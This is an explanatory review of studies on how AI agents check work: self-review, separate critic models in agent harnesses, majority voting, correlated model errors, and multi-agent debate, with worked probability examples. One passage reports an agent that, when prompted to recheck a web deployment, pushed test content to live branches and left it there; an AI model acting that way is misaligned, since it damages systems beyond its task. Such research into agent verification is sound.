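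The benefit of a review also depends on how much checking the writer has already done. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude and OpenAI's Codex review their own and each other's programs, and self-review had opposite effects on the two. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that Claude Opus 4.7 had already caught most of the errors a reader could find during its reasoning, whereas Codex's drafts left more to correct. Some repairs had little to do with judgement, such as one in which the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grading software from reading the program.

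### Checking an agent's work by running it

All of Song's reviewers judged a finished text, but an agent that builds software can also run what it has made. A harness is the program that supplies an agent's tools and instructions and controls when it can stop. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of building checks into a harness. It used seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.7-Code, on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-bench Verified (fixes to real software).

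In some designs, the harness sent the agent a message when it tried to finish, and the agent checked its own work. In others, a separate critic examined the work and returned its findings to the agent, which could then make repairs. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model, in a fresh context. It could run the agent's work but not change it. The table gives the average change in the percentage of tasks solved, compared with no added check.

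| Check at the end of the task | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Agent runs and checks its work | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Harness rejects the work without a reason | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Critic sees the changes, starts from the task | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Critic sees the changes, tests the agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Critic sees the whole run, starts from the task | +9.5 | +3.9 |
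| Critic sees the whole run, tests the agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

The unexplained rejection is surprisingly effective. Every agent received a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, whether or not that was true. In the FlipFlop experiment, challenges with no information lowered accuracy, but those models could only reconsider their answers, while these agents could go back and run their code. The best self-checking design, which sent the rejection early if the agent was running short of time, gained 6.0 and 6.2 points on the two benchmarks. But designs with a rejection cost 1.48 to 1.76 times as much as no check, compared with 1.00 to 1.25 times for designs with a critic, including the repairs.

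Several differences could explain the critic's advantage. It was a different model from every agent, and it started without the agent's history. It also had detailed instructions to list the requirements, run the work against each one and calculate the expected results independently, while the self-checking agents got only a few sentences. Superior ability probably isn't the full explanation, because the critic also helped Qwen3.7-Max, a more expensive model from the same family, by 10.7 to 19.0 points on Terminal-Bench. But the study doesn't show how much a new context would have helped with the same model and instructions.

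The transcripts show how the critic helped. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates on lines containing an internet address. It tested the pattern and declared the work finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed the date. Given this example, the agent rewrote the pattern and passed. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max was translating a COBOL program into Python, and the critic tried a payment larger than the account balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the problem and then fixed it.

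In both cases, the critic gave the agent something it could run. This also protects against false alarms, because the agent can test a supposed bug before changing its code.

Checking work by running it can also damage it. When the harness prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a web deployment, the agent pushed test content to the live branches, left it there and failed the task. A critic that can't modify the work avoids this kind of damage.

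#### How much to show the critic, and how often to use it

The critic saw either just the agent's changes or the whole run, including the agent's reasoning and commands. From the whole run, the critic can see which checks the agent skipped, but it also sees the agent's reasons for believing it succeeded. On Terminal-Bench the critic did better with the whole run, and on SWE-bench Verified the results were mixed. On a third set, made up of 18 visual tasks such as building a game or a poster, human raters preferred the work that followed a review of the changes alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes, partly because a critic that read the whole run cost 29% to 43% more on the coding tasks. Differences of two or three points between designs are weak evidence either way, because with so few tasks and three attempts at each, one run moves a model's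 score by about a point.

Further reviews helped, but the gains shrank quickly. On Terminal-Bench, one round with one critic reached 62.7%, two rounds 65.6% and four rounds 66.1%. When several critics worked at once without seeing each other's findings, the score was 64.4% with two critics and 65.8% with four. Four critics cost 19% less than four rounds because the agent received all the objections together and made its repairs once. These scores are averages, and results differed widely between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

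This can be reconciled with Song's finding that a second round does harm. Song scored the reviewer's list, where every unfounded complaint counts against the reviewer, while Zhang and colleagues scored the finished work. Zhang and colleagues' later rounds also had new material to review, because the agent had changed its work and the critic reran the tests that had failed.

### How a model can check better than it writes

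*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can catch errors in its own work, using Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model made ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks of office and coding work, then checked its own attempts without access to the correct answers or the marking scheme.

Comparing the attempts shows the checker where to look. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, the researchers compared the specific figures and conclusions in Claude's ten attempts. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer only 47%. When all ten agreed, they were wrong 34% of the time.

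VeriHarness uses one session to find disagreements between attempts and try to settle them using the task's files, and another to look for reasons to doubt the claims that all the attempts share. A third session reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and revises it. In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's 2025 revenue from its final financial report. Two attempts give $100 million, citing a draft, and one gives $120 million, citing the final report. The first session checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. The second checks the currency, on which all three attempts agree, and finds that the figures are in euros. The revised answer is €120 million, which none of the attempts had given.

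The next table gives the average scores across the five benchmarks. Every method except the single attempt had the same ten attempts to work with.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with file access, picks an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, picks an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Same model with file access, picks and revises | 50.7 | 53.1 |
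| VeriHarness, picks and revises | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The checker is better placed than the writer to use what it knows, though it has no knowledge the writer lacked. It can see where the attempts differ on a figure, which a single attempt can't reveal, and spend all its effort on that figure instead of producing a whole report. It also has a library of written checking procedures, such as confirming that a growth rate covers the years in its label. The writer could also have opened the version history, but had no particular reason to.

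Removing one part at a time shows roughly what each contributes. Removing the written procedures lowered the final score by 2.1 points for Gemini and 2.3 for Claude. Putting the two investigations in a single session lowered it by only 0.8 points for both. This fits Song's corrected result, in which a fresh context by itself made little difference.

The system had much more trouble with mistakes that all ten attempts shared. On APEX-Agents, the attempt Claude chose scored 6.1 points above the average attempt when the attempts disagreed and 0.6 points above it when they gave the same answer. The session that challenged shared claims never rejected a correct one, but it approved many that were wrong. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error was in a later step.

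### Why outside evidence differs from a second opinion

A reviewer in a new session, or a model from another company, can question whether the conference hall has 400 seats, but it can't supply the figure of 240 unless the text contains it or the model learned it in training.

A reviewer's approval is worth more if the reviewer would have objected to a wrong claim. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

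odds after approval = odds before × P(approval if right) / P(approval if wrong)

Suppose the seat count has a 60% chance of being right, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If a lenient reviewer approves 95% of right claims and 85% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds by only 1.12 and raises the probability to 63%. If a lookup on the venue's website would confirm 95% of right claims and 5% of wrong ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the probability to 97%. More approvals from copies of the lenient reviewer add little, because the copies tend to approve the same wrong claims.

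A test or a recalculation works like the lookup. When the critic ran MiniMax's search pattern, the result depended on the pattern, not on whether the critic found it convincing. Opinions are still useful for catching errors visible in the text, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs, and for deciding which test to run.

*Cross-Context Review* illustrates the difference with an example from its own production. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, mostly in numbers and structure, but missed that seven of the 15 bibliography entries had invented or incorrect author names. These were found only when another session was told to verify the references. The first published version still credited Tsui with two figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song removed them after checking every citation against its source.

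Outside evidence helps only if it bears on the claim being checked. In the coding study by Zhang and colleagues, two agents failed their tasks despite running real checks. Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled but did not notice that it had made word substitutions the task did not allow. DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a rewritten database query gave the right output but missed the requirement that it also run fast enough.

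The evidence must also have a different origin from the claim. The figure of 400 in the lunch order came from the planning document, so it would be 400 however many seats the hall had. The two probabilities in the formula are therefore equal, and the order is not evidence of the number of seats. To notice this, the reviewer has to find out where the order's figure came from, because comparing the two documents won't reveal it.

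Tests and calculations can also share an origin with the work they check. In a run without a critic, MiniMax wrote 39 tests for its search pattern, which passed them all but failed the benchmark's own test. The agent had written both the pattern and the tests from the same understanding of the task. A checker that recalculates a total from the same wrong column as the writer will get the same wrong total. Zhang and colleagues had Claude write new checking procedures based on its past failures. In separate runs on two benchmarks, it came up with the rule that a recalculation matching the existing attempts does not count as confirmation.

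## Majority voting and the problem of shared mistakes

Majority voting is the simplest way for agents to check one another, because each agent answers without having to read the others' work. In self-consistency, all the votes come from one model. The model writes several solutions, with enough randomness in the choice of words that they differ, and the system counts only the final answers.

A majority vote can correct an error that no agent would recognise, whereas self-review requires an agent to notice its own mistake. But voting only works this way if the agents make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

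### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, lists its assumptions. A group votes on two options, one of which is right. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above 0.5, and the voters decide independently. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

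P = sum of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here i is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n voters. By the theorem, P rises toward 1 as the group grows.

With three voters at p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, and with eleven voters this rises to 0.922. When p is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At p = 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352 with three voters and 0.247 with eleven.

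Later versions of the theorem relax some of its assumptions, though independence is harder to drop. Karge cites proofs that the voters can differ in accuracy as long as their average is above 0.5, and that a similar result holds for more than two options.

The theorem also applies to one question at a time, so a benchmark score is the wrong value for p. Suppose a model scores 70% overall because it is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A majority of eleven votes would then score about 80%, not the 92% that the theorem gives for p = 0.7. More votes would barely raise the score, because the majority is already almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second.

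### What a lead is worth

If the theorem's assumptions hold, a vote's reliability depends only on the winner's lead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right with probability 0.7. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A 2 to 0 vote would be exactly as reliable, because each pair of opposing votes cancels out.

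Split votes can therefore be common even when voting works well. If 20 independent advisers are each right with probability 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of votes.

A system can also save money by asking for votes only until one answer is far enough ahead. Under a first-to-ahead-by-k rule, it stops when one answer leads every other by k votes. With two possible answers, the probability that the right one wins has a simple formula.

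Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, made up of b wrong votes and b + k right ones. Its probability is p^(b + k) × (1 − p)^b. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^b × (1 − p)^(b + k). The original is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever the value of b. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the overall odds of a right decision are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. Converting the odds to a probability gives

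P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.9, a lead of one gives 0.9, a lead of two gives 0.988, and a lead of three gives 0.9986.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 mistakes.

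Each agent made a single move. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the agent replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system collected replies to the same prompt until one was k votes ahead, then passed the winning position to the next step. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because early tests suggested that such replies came from confused reasoning. With k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special reasoning training, the system made every move correctly.

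The formula shows why such a small lead is enough. If a task has s steps and all of them must be right, the probability of finishing without an error is the single-step probability raised to the power s:

P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Suppose agents are right 90% of the time on each of a million steps. If an answer must lead by k = 7 votes to be accepted, the chance of a wrong decision on any one step is about one in 4.8 million, and the chance of finishing without an error is 81%. With k = 8, these become one in 43 million and 98%. Achieving at least a 90% chance of no error therefore requires k = 8, which takes about ten votes per step on average. A task of 1,000 steps would need k = 5, so making the task a thousand times longer increases the required lead by only three votes.

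The agents in the experiment were much better than that, with error rates of around one in 1,000 for replies of normal length. At that rate, a lead of two would give a 37% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would give 99.9%.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which was only roughly true even here. If each vote had a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the first two votes should both have been wrong on about one of the million steps. This happened far more often when Meyerson and colleagues kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding such replies removed some of these double errors. A few steps were still unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

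The method suits tasks that can be divided in advance into small steps, where the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one. The answers must also be easy to compare, because the system counted only exact matches. Voting would take much more computation if each agent handled a longer stretch of the task, since two agents rarely agree on every move of a long sequence. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether agents could follow a plan, not devise one. The researchers also acknowledge that a short program could have solved the puzzle.

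Many errors that matter in practice don't meet these conditions. The conference hall's seating capacity is a short, easily compared answer, but nothing in the prompt makes 240 a more likely vote than 400.

### Counting correlated votes

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information is left when voters make the same mistakes. Suppose n voters have errors with the same variance V, and the correlation between any two voters' errors is c. The variance of their average error is V × (1 + (n − 1)c)/n. For m independent voters it would be V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

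m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Nine voters with a correlation of 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. As n grows, m approaches 1/c, so even an unlimited number of such voters would count as only 2.5 independent votes. The table lists the effective number of votes for several group sizes.

| Correlation between errors | 3 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
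| 0 | 3 | 9 | 25 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Researchers measure c for right-or-wrong answers by scoring each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlating two voters' scores across questions. The correlation can be high even if the voters didn't influence each other, because the same questions may be hard for both.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated these two effects. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They then split the error in each answer into the model's average error on that question and the remainder.

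After the average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors were practically uncorrelated between agents running the same model, as independent sampling should produce. But that average error accounted for a median of 91% of the variance. If the true value is 1,000 and a model's guesses centre on 10,000, combining thirty guesses reliably gives an answer near 10,000. The measured correlation between repeated answers from one model was 0.906, which makes thirty agents equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

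Teams of thirty agents running the same model had a median of 1.7% less error than a single agent. If their answers had been just as spread out but had no consistent bias on any question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

Using different models helped somewhat. The correlation between answers from two different models was 0.591, at which thirty agents are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. All 15 models shared a tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained a median of only 17% of the error tied to the question. The study could not separate the effect of similar training data from that of the questions themselves in the remaining error.

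### Nine judges from seven companies

Most of those models were small, and all were open-weight. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of larger models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3. On two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI they chose the better of two explanations, and on RewardBench the better of two chatbot responses. Each test had 1,000 items.

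The table compares the panel's accuracy (in per cent) with that of its best member. The last column is Kohli's estimate of what the panel would have scored if the same judges had made their errors independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
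| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. With independent errors, this should have happened on fewer than one.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. On MNLI, judges from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60. Neither rewording the prompt nor raising the temperature made much difference. When the judges reasoned before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

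A unanimous verdict was still informative, but less so than it appeared. The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 91%. When at least one disagreed, the majority was right 63% of the time. As Sasahara and colleagues point out, a user who sees only the votes can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. If five agents, each right with probability 0.7, independently give the same seat count, it is right with probability 0.986, but if all five copied it from the same brochure, the probability is still 0.7.

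The panel may be less bad than the "two effective votes" of the title suggests. On the first three tests, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. On some of these, the judges' shared "mistake" may be a reasonable reading. But this can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and shared errors also appeared on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

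The 22-point gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy on MNLI is also hard to interpret. The prediction accounts for each item's difficulty, but it measures difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. If some items are easy for people but hard for language models, they count as easy and the predicted accuracy is too high.

Comparing the panel with its best member is also a demanding test, because finding the best member requires questions with known answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so an operator who could not rank them would have gained about 4.5 points by using the panel instead of a judge chosen at random.

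### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The same distinction applies to a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that voting does not help, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average model score of about 75%.

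The models again made similar mistakes. When several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A plausible wrong option can therefore collect most of the votes, even when a few of the strongest models have the right answer.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This figure is called oracle accuracy, because reaching it would require always knowing which model to believe. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so Manrique and colleagues are too generous in taking the figure as evidence that the group collectively knows the answer. With so many voters, high oracle accuracy is a poor guide to how much accuracy a better voting rule could recover.

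Some of the hardest questions also required knowledge of a specific document and did not involve shared misconceptions. Two asked about a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one depended on a recent court ruling that may have come after the models' training. Adding more votes on such questions does not replace giving the models the document.

### 125 votes and five ways to count them

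*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other ways of counting votes are more reliable than a simple majority. It used five open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question.

Every question had two possible answers. The researchers used 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether a described situation makes sense, 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 forecasting questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

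They compared five rules for turning the votes into one answer:

- Majority vote.
- Highest confidence, which takes the answer from whichever response reports the most confidence.
- Confidence-weighted vote, in which more confident responses count for more.
- Prediction-weighted vote, in which a response counts for more if the model predicts that its answer will be popular.
- Surprisingly popular, which takes the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

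The last rule is meant to find a knowledgeable minority. Suppose 80% of a group believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 20% know it is Harrisburg. The first group expects 95% of people to say Philadelphia. The second knows the mistake is common and expects 80%. The average prediction is 92%, but only 80% vote for Philadelphia, so Harrisburg is more popular than expected and wins. The rule only works if some voters know the truth and expect the others to get it wrong.

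None of the five rules consistently beat a single response. The table shows each model's average accuracy for one response, then the accuracy of a majority vote over its 25 responses, both in per cent.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 → 28.7 | 61.1 → 61.0 | not reported | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 → 11.7 | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
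| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 → 8.7 | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 → 25.1 | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 → 20.2 | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

The models' confidence did little to help choose between answers, because it was about as closely related to how many other responses agreed as to whether the answer was correct. The models were much better at predicting the votes than at judging whether an answer was right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore suggest using predicted agreement to flag questions that need a search or a human check.

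#### Agreement about nothing

Models might agree on wrong answers because they learned the same false facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models would also agree when there were no facts to recall. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to the models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, so models choosing independently should agree only by chance.

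Several pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest value was about 0.35. For two models that use all four letters equally often, this means choosing the same letter for 51% of the strings instead of 25%. The pattern was similar with and without randomness in the models' word choices.

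This is good evidence that language models share habits in how they answer as well as knowledge. It doesn't show how much those habits contribute to errors on real questions, where the models can draw on relevant knowledge. The researchers attribute the agreement to shared biases in the models' weights and to similar architectures, but overlapping training data could also explain it.

#### How far the result extends

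The paper concludes that voting can't make answers more truthful unless something can check them, but its data don't fully support such a general claim. Each of the four benchmarks has a feature that limits what it can show about voting.

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models failed in testing. On a yes/no question, failing means choosing the only wrong answer, so the yes/no questions that remain are mostly ones that mislead models. All five models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the jury theorem itself predicts that voting won't help when accuracy is below 50%. The result does show that errors carry over from one model to another, since the five models failed questions chosen to defeat earlier ones. But it doesn't show how common such questions are in ordinary use.

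Reversing the surprisingly popular rule scored 80% on these questions, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take as a sign that the rule tends to pick wrong answers. But reversing almost any rule would have scored well here. Reversing each model's majority vote would have scored between 71% and 91%.

The forecasting questions have a simpler problem, which is that a single response was right about half the time, so the model had little or no knowledge for a vote to use. When p = 0.5, majority voting does not improve accuracy even if the voters are perfectly independent.

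The Com2Sense results are strange. GPT-OSS-20B's responses were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of questions. Even if every response was right on the questions where the vote was right, at least 39% of responses must have been right on the questions where the vote was wrong. Many votes would then have been close, and close votes should change easily when the model answers again. But when the researchers changed the temperature, the most common answer changed for only 1.5% of the combinations of model and question on this benchmark. A difference in how they scored individual responses and majority votes seems more likely than a real drop in accuracy.

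BoolQ is the closest to an ordinary test. Voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 5.9 points and Qwen3-32B's by 2.2, and barely changed the scores of the other three models. With only 100 questions, each voting score has a margin of error of about eight points or more, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

#### Voting in mathematics

Voting can improve accuracy in mathematics without an outside check. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, self-consistency raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K by more than 11 points with no such check. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting works in mathematics because an outside check can filter out wrong answers, but their own experiment didn't use one. They sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the most common answer was right on 74% to 96% of them, depending on the model.

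A better explanation is that mathematical problems have many possible wrong answers. If 40% of the votes are right, the right answer loses on a yes/no question, because all the other votes go to the same alternative. On a maths problem, the other 60% may be spread over a dozen wrong answers, so 40% is enough to win. In this respect, yes/no questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although the paper calls them the most favourable.

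Wrong answers in mathematics sometimes cluster. On the MATH problems where the vote failed, the most common wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong responses. Clustering is most likely in these cases, since a wrong answer usually needs a large share of the votes to win. When more than one model failed a MATH problem, they settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time, which is a fairer sign of shared mistakes.

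Majority voting succeeds on a question only when the right answer is the most common one. How often that happens depends on the model as well as the subject. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, the most common answer was wrong 3.9% of the time for one model and 75.8% for another.

### Mixed teams and learned weights

Two other ways to improve a vote are to choose voters with different weaknesses and to give some voters more weight. The results for both are mixed.

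In the estimation study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, teams that combined models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams built from each of those models alone, a larger improvement than the 1.7% gained by asking one model thirty times. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best single-model team. Mixing models therefore protects an operator who doesn't know which one is best, but an operator who does know should use that model alone.

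In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found a case where a group did beat its best member. He asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events from an online prediction market. The models included small local ones and larger ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro. To combine the 15 estimates into one, he then trained a small neural network and, separately, a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight.

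Both programs learned from 160 questions whose outcomes were known by September 2025. Douven tested them on 94 later questions, whose answers could not have been in any model's training data. He scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Both programs scored better than every individual model and simple averages of the 15 estimates. The logistic regression did about as well as the neural network, so the advantage seems to come from weighting the models suitably.

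This is compatible with the chance-level forecasts in *Consensus is Not Verification*. Douven used stronger models and asked for probabilities, which distinguish a guess of 51% from one of 95%. His programs could also use disagreements between particular models, which a majority vote ignores. Still, 94 questions is a small test, and the models were considerably less accurate than the human prediction market.

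Weighting the votes helped Kohli's panel much less. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised its score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, without using the correct answers, lowered it to 70.7%. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

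A related idea is to let unreliable voters abstain. In Karge's model, agents first answer practice questions and learn after each one whether they were right. They vote on the final question only if they have become confident that their accuracy is above a threshold, such as 50%. Karge proves that the majority of those who still vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, but the proof assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that each agent's accuracy is fixed. Agents that are usually reliable will still vote on a question they all get wrong because they share the same mistake.

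Learned weights and practice questions both depend on correct answers from outside the group, and new questions must resemble the ones used for training. An operator could check past answers about venues and learn to give less weight to agents that rely on old brochures. But if every agent votes for 400 seats when the correct number is 240, changing the weights can't correct the result.

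## Agents that read one another's answers and revise

Voting alone counts only the agents' answers. In a debate, the agents read one another's reasons before the final vote, so one agent with good evidence may persuade the rest.

### How a debate runs

A debate begins like a vote, with each agent answering the question alone and explaining its answer. The system then sends every agent the question again, along with its own previous answer and the other agents' answers and explanations, and asks for an updated answer. All the agents reply at once, so each responds to what the others wrote in the round before. After a set number of revisions, the system takes the most common answer. (Some papers count the first answers as a round, so "three rounds" can mean two revisions.)

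As agents are added, the amount they read grows much faster than the amount they write. With n agents and t revisions, the agents write n(t + 1) replies and read n(n − 1)t replies from their peers. Three agents with two revisions write nine replies and read 12, while ten agents with two revisions write 30 and read 180. Some designs reduce the reading by showing each agent only a few peers' replies, or by having one central agent read everything and write the update.

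### The early claim for debate

Du and colleagues proposed this protocol in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, and reported gains on arithmetic and factual questions. Later that year, Huang and colleagues reran it with GPT-3.5 and found that a plain vote over the same number of replies scored about five points higher on GSM8K than the debate did. Voting alone could therefore provide most of the apparent benefit of discussion.

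Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found another possible reason for the early results. When they extracted the agents' final answers with Du's method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.3% on GSM8K with debate and 67.0% with a vote. When they told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The software had been marking correct replies as wrong because it failed to extract their answers. Revision may have given agents a second chance to write an answer the software could extract.

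Choi and colleagues then compared debate with voting on seven tests, using five copies of the same model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer averaged 72.1%, a vote on the first answers 76.9%, and a debate with two revisions 73.8%. The vote used five replies per question, and the debate used 15. After five revisions, the debate average fell to 70.5%, below the single-answer average.

Nearly all of the vote's advantage came from two tests. It scored 99.0% on short calculations, against 76.0% for debate, and it also scored higher on GSM8K. On the other five tests, which covered medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgements of helpfulness, the two methods were within three points. With 126 to 300 questions per test, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Three GPT-4 agents also did about equally well with either method on four tests.

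### Why average belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer. It draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution defined by these weights, then uses those probabilities to draw its answer. Averaged over both draws, the chance that an agent gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the total weight.

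Suppose five identical agents each give the right answer, 240 seats, a weight of 3 and a wrong answer, 400 seats, a weight of 2. Each agent's belief in the right answer is then 3/5, or 0.6, and it answers 240 with that probability. Every agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. If three agents said 240, the weights become 6 and 4, and the belief stays at 0.6. If four said 240, the belief rises to 0.7, and if only one did, it falls to 0.4.

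To see what happens on average, let S be an agent's total weight and p its belief in the right answer, so the weight on the right answer is pS. The agent reads n answers, of which np should be right on average. Therefore

expected new belief = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money over a series of fair bets, which goes up and down, but no bet makes the gambler richer on average. Similarly, a single debate can move agents towards the truth or away from it, but the expected change is zero.

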